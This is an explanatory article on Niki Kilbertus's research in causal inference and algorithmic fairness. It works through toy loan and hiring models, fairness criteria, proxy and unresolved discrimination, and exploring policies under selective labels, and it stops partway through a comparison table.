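# Niki Kilbertus's research on causal inference and algorithmic fairness

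## Who is Niki Kilbertus, and what does his work assume the reader knows?

Niki Kilbertus is a professor of computer science at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) and leads a research group at Helmholtz Munich, a biomedical research centre. He works on causal inference, which uses data to work out what would happen if somebody changed something. He became known for applying it to algorithmic fairness, the study of when computer systems that make decisions about people treat some of them unfairly because of their gender, race or a similar characteristic.

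According to Helmholtz Munich's *Dr. Prof. Niki Kilbertus*, he grew up in Austria, studied mathematics and physics in Regensburg, and then took a doctorate in a joint programme of the University of Cambridge and the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. He finished it in 2020, started his Helmholtz group the same year and joined TUM in 2021. In September 2025 the European Research Council gave him a Starting Grant, its award for early-career researchers, for DYNAMICAUS, a project on interventions in complex systems (MCML, *Niki Kilbertus Receives Prestigious ERC Starting Grant*, 2025).

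Kilbertus is also a principal investigator at the Munich Center for Machine Learning (MCML), which TUM runs jointly with Ludwig-Maximilians-Universität (LMU). The centre began in 2018 as one of six German centres of excellence for AI, with temporary project funding. After a favourable evaluation, the federal research ministry and the state of Bavaria made the funding permanent, at 19.6 million euros a year according to LMU's *Great success for AI research in Munich* (2022). According to MCML's *About*, the centre has more than 70 principal investigators and associates and over 350 junior members.

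### From ethics to scientific modelling

TUM created the professorship with ethics in mind. Its 2019 advert, *Tenure Track Assistant Professor in Ethics in Systems Design and Machine Learning*, asked for an expert in "data science and systems ethics, and algorithm and systems accountability". An earlier version of MCML's *Research Group Niki Kilbertus* gave him the job title from that advert and described a team studying how algorithms and humans interact, "with a focus on ethical consequences and trustworthiness". The current version calls him "Professor for AI in Scientific Modeling" and lists the team's interests as AI for science, dynamical systems (systems that change over time according to rules), reinforcement learning and causality. The description no longer mentions ethics.

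Kilbertus's move from ethical machine learning to scientific modeling has no clear date. In June 2024, MCML's *Leopoldina Prize for Young Scientists for Niki Kilbertus* (2024), which reported his prize from Germany's national academy of sciences, still called him a professor of ethical machine learning. By September 2025 he was recruiting doctoral students for "methods-driven ML for scientific modeling", according to TUM and Helmholtz Munich's *PhD (f/m/x) in Machine Learning for Scientific Modeling* (2025). His job titles seem to have changed more slowly than his research, as Helmholtz Munich still lists the ethics professorship a few lines below a description of him as working on AI for science. Ethics also remains part of his plans. Helmholtz Munich's *Niki Kilbertus Receives ERC Starting Grant for Causal Analysis in Complex Systems* says that an ethicist is to work inside DYNAMICAUS from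 the start.

The publications show the shift more clearly than the titles do. MCML lists 38 works by members of the group between 2022 and 2026, on subjects such as differential equations, gene interactions, climate models and power grids. Only one, a 2026 paper on lending and other sequential decisions, has "fairness" in its title. Counting titles is a crude measure, and the list is incomplete. It omits a 2022 paper on fairness in clinical trials that Kilbertus co-wrote. Still, fairness makes up a small part of the Munich output.

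Kilbertus's best-known fairness papers date from his doctoral years in Tübingen and Cambridge. His Cambridge thesis, *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021), brings together four of them: a 2017 paper on discrimination and causality, a 2018 paper on training fair models while the sensitive data stay encrypted, a 2019 paper on what happens to fairness guarantees when the causal assumptions are slightly wrong, and a 2020 paper on lending decisions. Causal inference is the main link between these papers and his later scientific work, and both rely on a small set of concepts.

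### Causal concepts in a loan application

Suppose a bank must decide whom to lend to. Five variables are enough for a toy version, in which every number is invented:

- A is the applicant's gender, 0 for a woman and 1 for a man.
- R is the local economy where the applicant lives, 1 if strong and 0 if weak. Both are equally common, among women and men alike.
- X is the applicant's yearly income in thousands of euros.
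- Y is the true outcome, 1 if the applicant would repay a loan and 0 if not.
- Ŷ (read "Y-hat") is the bank's prediction of Y. The bank lends whenever it predicts repayment.

Gender is here the *protected attribute*, a characteristic on which decisions should not improperly depend. Two values are an obvious simplification.

A *causal graph*, also called a directed acyclic graph (DAG), is a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their direct effects and never form a loop. In this example, arrows run from A and R to X, from X and R to Y, and from X to Ŷ. Missing arrows are assumptions too. Leaving out an arrow from A to Y assumes that gender affects repayment only through income. Kilbertus points out that the arrow into the prediction, Ŷ, differs from the others, which describe how the world works, because the bank chooses what goes into Ŷ and can change it.

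*Structural equations* fill in the graph. Each gives a variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, which stands for everything the graph leaves out:

X = 30 + 6A + 10R + N₁

Y = 1 if N₂ ≤ (20 + X + 20R)/100, and otherwise 0

Ŷ = 1 if X ≥ 40, and otherwise 0

The noise N₁ is either −5 or +5, with equal chance. N₂ is a random number between 0 and 1, so the second equation means that an applicant repays with a probability of 20 + X + 20R per cent. The bank's rule has no noise. The equations work like assignments in a computer program, with the right-hand side determining the left, whereas an equation in ordinary algebra has no direction and can be solved for any variable. Changing somebody's gender in this model therefore changes their income, but changing their income doesn't change their gender.

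The local economy R is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables that can make them move together even if neither affects the other. In a strong economy, people earn more and also repay more often at any given income. Kilbertus's usual example, which appears in MCML's *From Physics Dreams to Algorithm Discovery* (2025), is a non-invasive treatment for kidney stones that seems to work better than the alternative, but doctors mostly give it to patients with smaller stones.

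Confounders are the reason for distinguishing *conditioning* from *intervention*. Conditioning on an income of 45 means selecting the applicants who happen to earn 45. In this model they all live in a strong economy, since no other combination of values adds up to 45, and they repay with probability 85 per cent. Applicants who earn 25 all live in a weak economy and repay with probability 45 per cent, which is 40 percentage points lower.

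An intervention, written do(X = 45), sets income to 45 from outside, as a government might, and so cuts the arrows into X. The local economy no longer affects income, and half of the people earning 45 now live where the economy is weak. The average probability of repayment is 75 per cent, compared with 55 per cent under do(X = 25). Income therefore accounts for only 20 points of the 40-point gap in the bank's records. This may not matter to a bank that only wants to forecast repayment, but a government weighing an income supplement would expect twice the actual benefit. If nobody had recorded R, the government could not detect the mistake from figures on income and repayment alone.

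A *counterfactual* is what would have happened to the same individual had some variable been different. For example, if a bank turns down a woman who earns 35 in a weak economy, a counterfactual question is whether it would have lent to her had she been a man. Calculating the answer takes three steps.

1. Use what is known about her to recover her noise term. Since 35 = 30 + 0 + 0 + N₁, it must be +5.
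2. Set A to 1 and leave her noise term and her local economy alone.
3. Recompute. Her income becomes 30 + 6 + 0 + 5 = 41, and the bank lends.

An intervention lacks the first step. Under do(A = 1), an applicant drawn at random has an income of 31, 41 or 51 and gets the loan with a probability of 75 per cent. For this particular woman, the answer is a definite yes, because her record determines her noise term.

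*Counterfactual fairness*, which Matt Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017, requires that a person's prediction be the same if they had belonged to another group. The bank violates it here even though its rule doesn't use gender, because income carries information about gender. For the same reason, deleting the protected attribute from the inputs, which the literature calls "fairness through unawareness", fails in most applications.

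This is harder in practice than the toy model suggests, because somebody has to supply the equations and no data set contains the loan decision that the woman would have received as a man. The question itself is also unclear. Kilbertus gives the example of a pregnant woman whose job application fails. We could imagine her born male or only perceived as male by the recruiter, and it is unclear whether the imagined man would be pregnant. The 2017 paper avoids part of this difficulty by intervening on things that people can change, such as the name on an application.

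### Fairness without a causal graph

Most early work on algorithmic fairness avoided these puzzles by using *observational criteria*. These depend only on the joint distribution of the prediction, the protected attribute, the features and the outcome, so anyone with a table of past cases can check them.

*Demographic parity* requires the prediction to be independent of the protected attribute:

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = 1)

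The same share of each group must get loans. The bank above fails this requirement because it lends to a quarter of the women and three quarters of the men.

*Equalized odds*, which Moritz Hardt and colleagues introduced in 2016, requires independence given the true outcome:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 0) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, A = 1), for y = 0 and y = 1

Among people who would repay, the chance of getting a loan must be the same in each group, and the same must be true among people who would default. A second hypothetical bank, with 100 applicants from each group and new numbers, meets this requirement but still violates demographic parity.

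| | A = 0, loan | A = 0, no loan | A = 1, loan | A = 1, no loan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 30 | 10 | 60 | 20 |
| Would default | 15 | 45 | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 55 | 65 | 35 |

In both groups the bank lends to 75 per cent of those who would repay (30 of 40, and 60 of 80) and to 25 per cent of those who would default (15 of 60, and 5 of 20). Equalized odds therefore holds, even though 45 per cent of one group and 65 per cent of the other get loans. The table also includes outcomes for people the bank turned away, which no real bank has. The lending papers of 2020 and 2026 deal with this missing data.

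The mismatch arises because the groups have different *base rates*. The base rate p is the share of a group that would repay, which is 40 per cent in one group and 80 per cent in the other. If TPR (the true positive rate) is the share of those who would repay who get loans, and FPR (the false positive rate) is the share of those who would default who get loans, a group's overall loan rate is FPR + p × (TPR − FPR). If the two groups have the same TPR and FPR but different p, their loan rates can be equal only when TPR equals FPR, which means that the bank's predictions are useless for distinguishing those who would repay from those who would default.

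Researchers disagree about which criterion is fairer. Kilbertus relays two objections to demographic parity, both from Hardt's group. The first is that it is too weak, because an employer could interview the best tenth of one group and the worst tenth of the other and still satisfy the criterion. The second is that it is too strong, because it rules out even a perfect predictor when base rates differ between groups. Equalized odds avoids both objections, but it assumes that the recorded outcome is a legitimate standard, even though past discrimination may have shaped that outcome.

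Lenders and courts have good reason to want a third criterion, *calibration*, which in this literature requires a given prediction to come true equally often in both groups. The second bank also fails this criterion. Of the people it lends to, 67 per cent repay in the first group (30 of 45) and 92 per cent in the second (60 of 65), so a loan approval predicts repayment less reliably in the first group.

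Better modelling will not generally cure this. Write PPV, for positive predictive value, for the share of borrowers who repay. Counting the cells of the table gives, within each group,

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

For the first group that is 0.667 × 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.25, as it should be. If the two groups must have the same FPR, TPR and PPV, then p/(1 − p) must also be equal, unless the bank makes no false approvals. Calibration also applies to the people the bank rejects, which rules out most cases of that exception. Calibration and equalized odds are therefore compatible only if the base rates are equal or the predictor is perfect. Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues published results of this kind in 2017.

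The conflict had already surfaced in public in 2016, when reporters at ProPublica charged that COMPAS, a tool American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, was biased, because among people who did not go on to reoffend, black defendants had received worse scores than white ones. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores were calibrated. Both could be right about the numbers, since ProPublica's complaint was about error rates and the company's defence was about what a score means. Kilbertus concludes that nobody can satisfy every fairness criterion at once, and that the choice has to depend on the application. Another problem, raised in his 2017 paper, is that two causal graphs can produce the same joint distribution, in which case no observational criterion can tell them apart, even if only one involves discrimination.

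## How does the 2017 paper define and remove discrimination?

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) asked what people are willing to assume about how the data were generated, instead of searching for the right statistical criterion for fairness. Four of Kilbertus's five co-authors worked at the Max Planck Institute in Tübingen, and the fifth, Moritz Hardt, worked at the University of California, Berkeley.

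### Berkeley admissions and two kinds of suspicion

The paper's opening example is graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. The university admitted 44 per cent of the men who applied and 35 per cent of the women, but the gap mostly vanished within departments. *Fairness and Machine Learning* (Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, 2022) gives figures for the six largest departments, four of which admitted women at a higher rate than men. About half of the men who applied to these six chose the two departments that admitted most of their applicants, compared with 7 per cent of the women.

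In the causal graph, arrows run from gender (A) to department choice (X) and from department choice to the admission decision (R). There may also be a direct arrow from A to R. From here on, R stands for the decision or prediction (Ŷ in the loan example), not the local economy.

Most people would find the direct arrow objectionable, but the path through department choice is harder to judge. Kilbertus and his co-authors call a variable *resolving* if the protected attribute influences it in a way we accept as non-discriminatory. A prediction shows *unresolved discrimination* if at least one directed path (a chain of arrows all pointing the same way) runs from A to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. This is the sceptic's view, on which every path from A is suspect unless a resolving variable blocks it. If department choice is resolving, Berkeley's admissions show unresolved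 discrimination only if the direct arrow exists; otherwise, they show it even if no admissions committee ever looked at an applicant's gender.

If there are no resolving variables, the definition forbids every directed path from A to R, much as demographic parity forbids any dependence between them. If the true outcome Y is the only resolving variable, the definition resembles equalized odds. The match is not exact, because a confounder can make A and R dependent even when no directed path connects them.

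The benevolent view starts from the opposite presumption and allows every path from A except those that pass through a *proxy*, a variable such as a name that A influences and that we judge an improper basis for the prediction. A path of this kind creates only *potential* proxy discrimination, because influences along different paths may cancel. The full definition therefore uses an intervention. A prediction shows no *proxy discrimination* if, for any two values p and p′ of the proxy,

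P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))

The outer P stands for probability and the inner P stands for the proxy. If somebody changed every applicant's name, the distribution of predictions would have to stay the same.

The same rule can be discriminatory under one view but not the other. In the loan example, gender affected the bank's decision only through income. A sceptic who doesn't accept income as a resolving variable finds discrimination, while a benevolent observer who doesn't regard income as a proxy finds none.

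### Why the data cannot settle it

Theorem 1 establishes that no observational criterion can, in general, determine whether the most accurate possible predictor of Y shows unresolved discrimination. The proof consists of two models that generate identical data. In both, A and Y take the values −1 and +1, and every normal distribution has variance 1.

| Step | Model in which X₁ causes Y | Model in which Y causes X₁ |
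|---|---|---|
| 1 | Toss a fair coin for A. | Toss a fair coin for A. |
| 2 | Draw X₁ from a bell curve, centred on 2A with probability 88% and on 0 otherwise. | Let Y equal A with probability 88%, and −A otherwise. |
| 3 | Let Y be +1 with a probability that rises with X₁: 12% at −1, 50% at 0 and 88% at +1. | Draw X₂ from a bell curve centred on Y. |
| 4 | Set X₂ = X₁ − A. | Set X₁ = X₂ + A. |

A table of a million people from one model would look just like a table from the other. In both, X₁ contains everything useful for predicting Y, so the best prediction is X₁ itself.

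Suppose an employer accepts X₁ as a resolving variable. If X₁ causes Y, A affects the best prediction only through X₁, so there is no unresolved discrimination. If Y causes X₁, the best predictor combines A with X₂, so A affects the prediction both directly and through Y and X₂. Both paths bypass X₁, so this predictor has unresolved discrimination. An observational criterion uses only the data, which are the same in both cases, so it must give the same result for both and will be wrong about one of them.

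The second conclusion depends on how the predictor is represented in the causal graph. A predictor that used X₁ instead of adding A to X₂ would output the same numbers, but every path from A to it would pass through the resolving variable. A definition based on paths can therefore classify two predictors differently even when their outputs are always the same.

The theorem also relies on both models violating *faithfulness*, statisticians' usual assumption that any independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph and not from numbers that happen to cancel. Where Y causes X₁, there is an arrow from A to Y, yet A adds no information about Y once X₁ is known. This holds only because the bell curve in step 3 has a variance of exactly 1. Where X₁ causes Y, there is an arrow from A to X₂, yet A adds no information about X₂ once Y is known. If faithfulness held in both models, the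 two graphs would imply different independences and therefore different data.

Exact cancellations are rare in nature, but Kilbertus and colleagues argue that the theorem still matters because they arise naturally when people design predictors. Their own procedure for removing discrimination deliberately produces one.

### Removing the influence of a proxy

Consider a linear example with invented coefficients:

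P = A + N_P

X = 2A + 0.5P + N_X

R = λ_P P + λ_X X

Here A is gender coded as a number, P measures how strongly an applicant's first name signals gender, and X is a recruiter's rating, which the name influences. The employer wants to build a score R by choosing the weights λ_P and λ_X. A, N_P and N_X are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. The procedure has four steps.

1. Intervene on the proxy by setting P = p. The rating becomes X = 2A + 0.5p + N_X.
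2. Substitute this into the score, which gives R = (λ_P + 0.5λ_X)p + λ_X(2A + N_X).
3. Require p to drop out, which means that λ_P = −0.5λ_X.
4. Fit the one remaining weight to past data. The score is R = λ_X(X − 0.5P).

The employer therefore has to use the name to cancel its effect on the recruiter. Deleting P from the inputs would not work, since the rating would still rise by 0.5 for each unit of P. Deletion is enough when no directed path leads from the proxy to any feature.

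Regressing X on P and keeping the residual does not remove P's effect. The regression slope is the covariance of X and P, 2 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 3, divided by the variance of P, which is 2. This gives 1.5, three times the true effect, because A confounds P and X. Under the intervention, the residual X − 1.5P equals 2A + N_X − p, so it falls by 1 for every unit of P, a penalty twice as large as the employer's original bonus for a certain kind of name.

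Regressing X on P alone gives the correct value of 0.5 only if A does not affect both P and X. Otherwise, the employer can regress X on P and A together if it has recorded A. If it hasn't, it may need an instrumental variable, one that affects X only through P and shares no unmeasured cause with X.

The correction has a modest effect. In this example A accounts for 83 per cent of the variance of the raw rating X and 80 per cent of the variance of X − 0.5P. The faulty score X − 1.5P would cut A's share to 33 per cent. An employer who wanted to narrow the gap between men and women would do better with the faulty score, because the correct procedure removes the influence of the name but leaves the other influences of gender. Those influences are acceptable on the benevolent view, but a sceptic would not be satisfied.

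Kilbertus and colleagues also define an individual version, which compares people who have the same features X but different values of P. *Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) includes it in a survey of fairness definitions. In the linear example it conflicts with the main definition, because X − 0.5P gives the higher score to whichever of two applicants with the same rating has the lower P. Only a score that ignores the rating would satisfy both definitions.

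### Removing unresolved discrimination

The sceptic's version of the problem looks almost the same. Replace the proxy with a resolving variable E, such as relevant experience, and keep the coefficients:

E = A + N_E

X = 2A + 0.5E + N_X

R = λ_E E + λ_X X

The influence of A through E is now acceptable, and the employer wants to remove the rest. To isolate the remaining influence, the procedure replaces each person's E with a random draw from the overall distribution of E, which cuts the link from A to E. A's remaining contribution to the score is 2λ_X A.

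The employer can't cancel this term by adjusting λ_E, because E no longer contains information about A. The only solution is λ_X = 0, which discards X. That also removes the path from A through E to X, which the employer had accepted, and any useful information in N_X.

This problem can be solved if the score may use A directly. Adding a term λ_A A and setting λ_A = −2λ_X gives R = λ_E E + λ_X(X − 2A), where X − 2A equals 0.5E + N_X. In general, removing unresolved influence while keeping resolved influence requires the protected attribute as an input. The proxy case was easier because P, the term to subtract, was already an input. An organisation that forbids the use of gender can't make this correction, even though the correction is meant to make the decision depend less on gender.

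### Who chooses the labels?

The 2017 paper contains no experiments and states that its framework depends on a valid causal graph. The proxy procedure also depends on the form of the equations. Better data can help with both problems, but no data set shows whether a variable is resolving, a proxy or neither.

At Berkeley, for example, Barocas and colleagues point out that women may have avoided a department because its advertising discouraged them or because it had a record of treating women badly, in which case department choice would be part of the discrimination. They compare this with *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, in which an American company required a high-school diploma for better-paid jobs. The graph has the same shape, with education between race and employment, but the Supreme Court found no business necessity for the requirement and ruled against the company.

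Recent work has not removed this dependence on judgement. In *Causal Humility*, Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) observe that education or occupation can be a legitimate intermediate step in one account and a proxy for accumulated disadvantage in another. They distinguish this disagreement from uncertainty about hidden confounders or the direction of an arrow, and propose that anyone making a causal fairness claim should document the assumptions behind it. *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* (2026), a commentary on educational testing, similarly requires that the graph used in causal methods be accurate and that somebody justify the permitted paths. Kilbertus seems to accept the point about judgement, since his thesis describes formal fairness criteria as "mere candidates" that may capture part of what some people consider fair in a given context.

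Sometimes the law determines which causal paths are permissible. American employers may defend a disparity by showing that it arises from job-related criteria consistent with business necessity. *PopResume* (2026) applies this distinction to language models that screen résumés, separating disparities that run through permissible paths from those that don't. These permissible paths are similar to paths through a resolving variable.

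The 2017 definition fits insurance regulation less well. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) defines proxy discrimination statistically: rating variables should not substitute for the protected attribute. One test checks whether the other variables can predict the protected attribute, which would be a warning sign. The score X − 0.5P passes the 2017 definition but would do badly on this test because it still predicts A very well. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had removed proxy discrimination in the causal sense and still alarm a regulator who uses the term in the statistical sense.

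### Can gender or race be a cause?

A deeper objection is that the variable A may not satisfy *modularity*, an assumption of causal graphs. Modularity means that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that one could in principle change without altering the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) argue in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* that social categories don't meet this assumption.

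They use religion as an analogy. Belief in papal infallibility and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what Catholicism is, not effects of it in the way that a broken window is an effect of a thrown rock. If one drew a graph with arrows from "Catholic" to that belief and that practice, modularity would imply that an intervention could send all Catholics to a Saturday service at a synagogue instead and leave the rest of Catholicism unchanged.

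The authors say the same of sex and department choice at Berkeley. In their view, part of what sex means as a social category is that more men than women apply to study mathematics, so an analysis that holds department choice fixed changes the category whose effect it claims to measure. They add that the wrongness of sex discrimination depends on such patterns. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes acts irrationally, but nothing else in society depends on earlobes, so the rejection lacks what makes sex discrimination distinctively wrong.

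Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021) reach a related conclusion in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*. They mainly criticize counterfactual fairness, but a footnote extends the criticism to the 2017 paper. They argue that asking what would have happened to a person had they been of another race requires a theory of what race is, and that the theory that best fits the mathematics is the discredited one that treats race as a biological trait. They also reject replacing race with the perception of race, because one must still specify what people are perceiving.

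The focus on names and other proxies answers part of this. *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known experiment in which researchers randomly assigned Black-sounding or white-sounding names to résumés and sent the résumés to employers. Those with white-sounding names received 50 per cent more callbacks. The experiment literally intervenes on P, and its result doesn't depend on any theory of race.

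Calling the result *racial* discrimination depends on an assumption about how race relates to names. The 2017 graph connects race to names with an arrow, but if a name like Jamal is part of what constitutes race, that arrow is a mistake and the two cannot be separate variables in a modular graph. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann explicitly include the "language of proxies" in their criticism. The problem is greater for unresolved discrimination, because its definition follows paths from A and its removal procedure depends on what happens when A changes. Proxies therefore make it practical to intervene, but they don't settle the conceptual problem of what the intervention reveals.

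Mossé and colleagues propose to keep causal models by treating race as a summary of lower-level attributes, much as "red" summarises crimson and scarlet. If a bird pecks at anything red, both the colour and the shade can count as causes, although nobody could change the colour without changing the shade. Changing somebody's race would likewise mean changing some of the attributes that constitute it, so race and names belong in separate models at different levels. Somebody must still specify which attributes constitute race, and whether changing only a name adequately stands in for changing race. The proposal usefully makes these assumptions explicit, but people who disagree about them will still reach different conclusions.

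### Do causal rules harm the people they protect?

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) consider a college with limited places whose decision-makers all value academic success but differ in how much they value diversity. They prove that, for several causal definitions of fairness, the permitted admissions policies are almost always worse than some available alternative by every decision-maker's standards. In a simulation with 100,000 hypothetical applicants, each definition led to fewer graduates and a less diverse student body than the college could have had. Two of the definitions, counterfactual fairness and a version that restricts only certain paths from race to the decision, forced the college to admit everyone with the same probability, regardless of test scores.

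A later paper lists the 2017 paper among the approaches that limit the effect of protected attributes on decisions, but the later paper's results on accuracy don't apply to proxy discrimination. The relevant theorem concerns changes to the protected attribute A and requires the policy to be fair within at least two separate categories of applicant. The proxy definition changes the proxy P and makes a single comparison across the whole population. Removing proxy discrimination may still reduce accuracy, but this theorem doesn't establish that it must.

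Unresolved discrimination is closer to the theorem's subject. A policy that blocks every unresolved path from A also satisfies path-specific fairness for those paths, so the theorem should apply wherever its technical conditions hold.

The lottery arises when a change of race would alter different applicants' test scores by different, unpredictable amounts. If the change shifted every score by the same amount, the college could still select by score, using a different cut-off for each group. In the 2017 paper's linear equations, a one-unit change in A does shift every rating by the same amount. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform shifts to be the exception in practice.

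## What if decisions change the data, or people adapt to them?

The 2017 paper treats the data as fixed, but an algorithm that makes decisions can change the data it later learns from. A bank can only find out whether people repay if it lends to them, so its decisions determine which outcomes it records. People may also change their behaviour once they know what an algorithm rewards. Kilbertus has studied both effects in separate papers that use different models.

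Researchers call the first problem *selective labels*, because the outcome (the "label") appears only after a positive decision. Judges face it too, since a defendant who stays in jail has no chance to reoffend. In *Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions*, Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2019) asked how a decision-maker should act under selective labels. The paper dates from Kilbertus's doctoral years in Tübingen and Cambridge and appeared at a conference in 2020.

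Their starting point is the lender's profit, or *utility*. A loan that the borrower repays is worth 1 − c, a default costs c, and a refusal is worth nothing. Averaged over all applicants, this gives

u(π) = E[π(X, A) × (P(Y = 1 | X, A) − c)]

where π(X, A) is the probability that the bank lends to somebody with features X and protected attribute A. If c = 0.7, a repaid loan earns 0.3 and a default loses 0.7, so the bank breaks even when 70 per cent of borrowers repay. Fairness enters as a penalty:

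v(π) = u(π) − (λ/2)(b₀ − b₁)²

Here b₀ and b₁ are the share of each group that gets loans. The penalty is zero under demographic parity, and λ sets how much profit the bank will give up for parity.

### How a harsh start perpetuates itself

If a bank knew every applicant's true probability of repayment, it could lend to everyone whose probability was above a threshold, with a different threshold for each group if the fairness penalty required it. Real banks have to estimate that probability from past borrowers.

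Suppose a bank lends only to people with credit scores above 700, and all of them repay. People with scores of 650 would also be profitable, but the bank has no records of them. A rule that keeps refusing them fits the records as well as any other, so the bank can't detect the mistake from its data. Kilbertus and colleagues call an update to a rule *non-exploring* if the new rule still refuses everyone the old one refused. They prove that a bank that starts out too strict and makes only non-exploring updates never reaches the best rule. Many standard learning algorithms make such updates once they fit their training data perfectly, because they change the rule only in response to errors.

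The theorem doesn't cover a bank that extrapolates. A curve fitted to scores above 700 also gives a prediction for 650, and the bank might act on it. The paper's simulation with FICO credit scores shows that this can go badly. The population was 80 per cent white and 20 per cent black, and a new bank began with a cut-off between 500 and 800. It then fitted a logistic regression, a standard S-shaped curve for probabilities, to its repayment data and lent to anyone whose predicted probability of repaying was above c, which was 0.7.

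The researchers sampled 10,000 scores for each starting cut-off, enough to rule out a simple shortage of data, and evaluated the resulting rule on a million applicants. Starting cut-offs of 650 or more led to nearly useless rules, while more lenient ones could come close to the maximum profit. The nearly useless rules did achieve demographic parity, but a bank can also achieve that by refusing everybody.

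### Lending in order to learn

The proposed remedy is an *exploring policy*, which gives every kind of applicant some chance of a positive decision. The chance can be small, and a bank could provide it without a lottery by approving every tenth applicant below its cut-off.

The bank can use these few approvals to represent all the refusals if it weights them correctly. For example, the bank might approve 10 per cent of 1,000 applicants whom it would normally refuse, 80 per cent of whom would repay. About 80 of these 100 borrowers repay and 20 default, for a profit of 80 × 0.3 − 20 × 0.7 = 10. Each borrower had a one-in-ten chance of approval and so represents ten applicants. Multiplying the profit by 10 gives 100, which is what the bank would have earned by lending to all 1,000 (800 × 0.3 − 200 × 0.7). Statisticians call this method *inverse propensity weighting*.

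Exploring less makes the estimate less reliable. If the bank approved only 1 per cent, it would have ten borrowers, and about one time in eight the whole group would look unprofitable because too few of them repaid. With 100 borrowers, this would happen less than one time in a hundred.

The weighting also assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the decision and repayment. If loan officers refused applicants because of unrecorded interview answers that also predicted repayment, the weighted borrowers would no longer represent the people refused.

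Kilbertus and colleagues prove that a lender with enough data from any exploring policy can get as close as it likes to the best achievable value of v. Their proof uses policies that accept everyone the best rule would accept, plus a fraction 1/n of everyone else. As n grows, the loss from the extra loans shrinks toward zero. In each round of the practical algorithm, the lender applies its current policy, records what happens to the people it approved, weights the results and adjusts the policy slightly in the direction that raises v.

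In one synthetic test, the probability of repayment was below c in the middle of the score range and above it on either side. Threshold rules stopped at the upper edge of the dip because they never collected data on people with lower scores, whereas exploring policies found the best single cut-off. In this test, higher profit came with a larger gap between the groups, so exploration alone doesn't guarantee fairness.

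The test on real records used ProPublica's COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, with release as the positive decision and rearrest within two years as the bad outcome. The policies had no access to race, which was used only to measure fairness. Even without a fairness penalty, the exploring policies had consistently smaller gaps in release rates between white and other defendants. The threshold rule had slightly higher utility early on, but after round 100 the exploring policies were ahead even in average utility since the start, which includes the utility lost through their experiments. With a large enough fairness penalty, the exploring policies reached demographic parity but lost some utility.

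Each round involved 4,096 cases, so this took about 400,000 decisions, which the researchers simulated by drawing repeatedly from the same records. They acknowledge that selective labels probably already affected those records. The experiment therefore tests whether exploration can recover outcomes that the researchers hid, not outcomes that were missing from the start.

### The objection to random decisions

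Under a plain exploring policy, a bank sometimes refuses people it expects to repay. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that this may be wasteful for the bank and that the applicant could reasonably contest it. Their answer is the *semi-logistic policy*. The model gives each applicant a score s, and the bank lends with probability

1 if s ≥ 0, and 1/(1 + e^(−s)) if s < 0

Every applicant with a favourable score gets a loan, and everyone else has some chance of getting one. An applicant with s = 2 is certain to get the loan, whereas using the second formula for everyone would mean refusing about one in eight such people. The chance is 27 per cent at s = −1 and about 5 per cent at s = −3.

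Two people with identical records can still get different decisions if both score below zero. Applicants who score zero or above (s ≥ 0) contribute nothing to the policy's update formula, so the bank can correct misplaced confidence in them only through what it learns from others.

The semi-logistic policy helps less in criminal justice, where it would release some defendants by chance and they might harm strangers. The 2020 paper rejects releasing defendants by coin flip as unacceptable and leaves the ethics of milder randomisation here to a more general discussion.

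*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) discusses the legal problems that exploration raises. Treating similar people differently could violate European non-discrimination law, and a lender may be liable for individual decisions made while exploring even if the policy eventually benefits the group. American lending law has traditionally focused on a model's inputs, which reveal little when the same inputs can lead to different decisions.

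The exploring policies in the 2020 paper were also slow to overtake the threshold rule, needing 50 rounds by Lee and colleagues' reading. A bank that revised its policy every quarter would wait more than twelve years. Lee and colleagues regard the legal status of such methods in credit and insurance as unclear and don't claim that their own methods comply with the law.

A fixed threshold has drawbacks too, because the bank refuses the same kinds of people every time and never learns whether they would have repaid. The case for exploration seems reasonably strong for small loans, although a default hurts the borrower as well as the bank. It is much weaker for releasing defendants.

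### Ten quarters of simulated lending

The 2026 paper, two of whose five authors (Kilbertus and Kirtan Padh) work in Munich, builds on the semi-logistic idea. It mainly offers a vocabulary for auditing systems that make decisions in sequence, and distinguishes six kinds of uncertainty:

1. Desired state: how much of the existing inequality should the decision-maker correct?
2. Representation: how far does the data set differ from the population?
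3. Measurement: do the recorded features capture what they are meant to?
4. Model: could another model make better decisions?
5. Prediction: how uncertain is the forecast for this particular applicant?
6. Feedback: what would have happened to the people who were refused?

Lee and colleagues classify the first kind as reducible through better understanding, but concede that this classification is partly subjective. Data alone cannot settle it, as with the choice of resolving variables in the 2017 paper.

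Their simulations address the last three kinds. Prediction uncertainty matters for fairness because banks have less data on groups they used to exclude. Suppose two applicants each have a predicted repayment probability of 65 per cent, with a margin of error of 3 points for one and 10 for the other, and the threshold for a loan is 70 per cent. A bank that lends whenever the top of an applicant's range exceeds the threshold approves only the second. The researchers distinguish this rule from affirmative action because it responds to uncertainty and not to group membership.

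They compared five methods, all based on logistic regression:

| Method | How it treats applicants it might otherwise refuse |
|---|---|
| Naive | Makes no exploratory loans |
| Naive exploration | Lends to a random few in an uncertain middle range |
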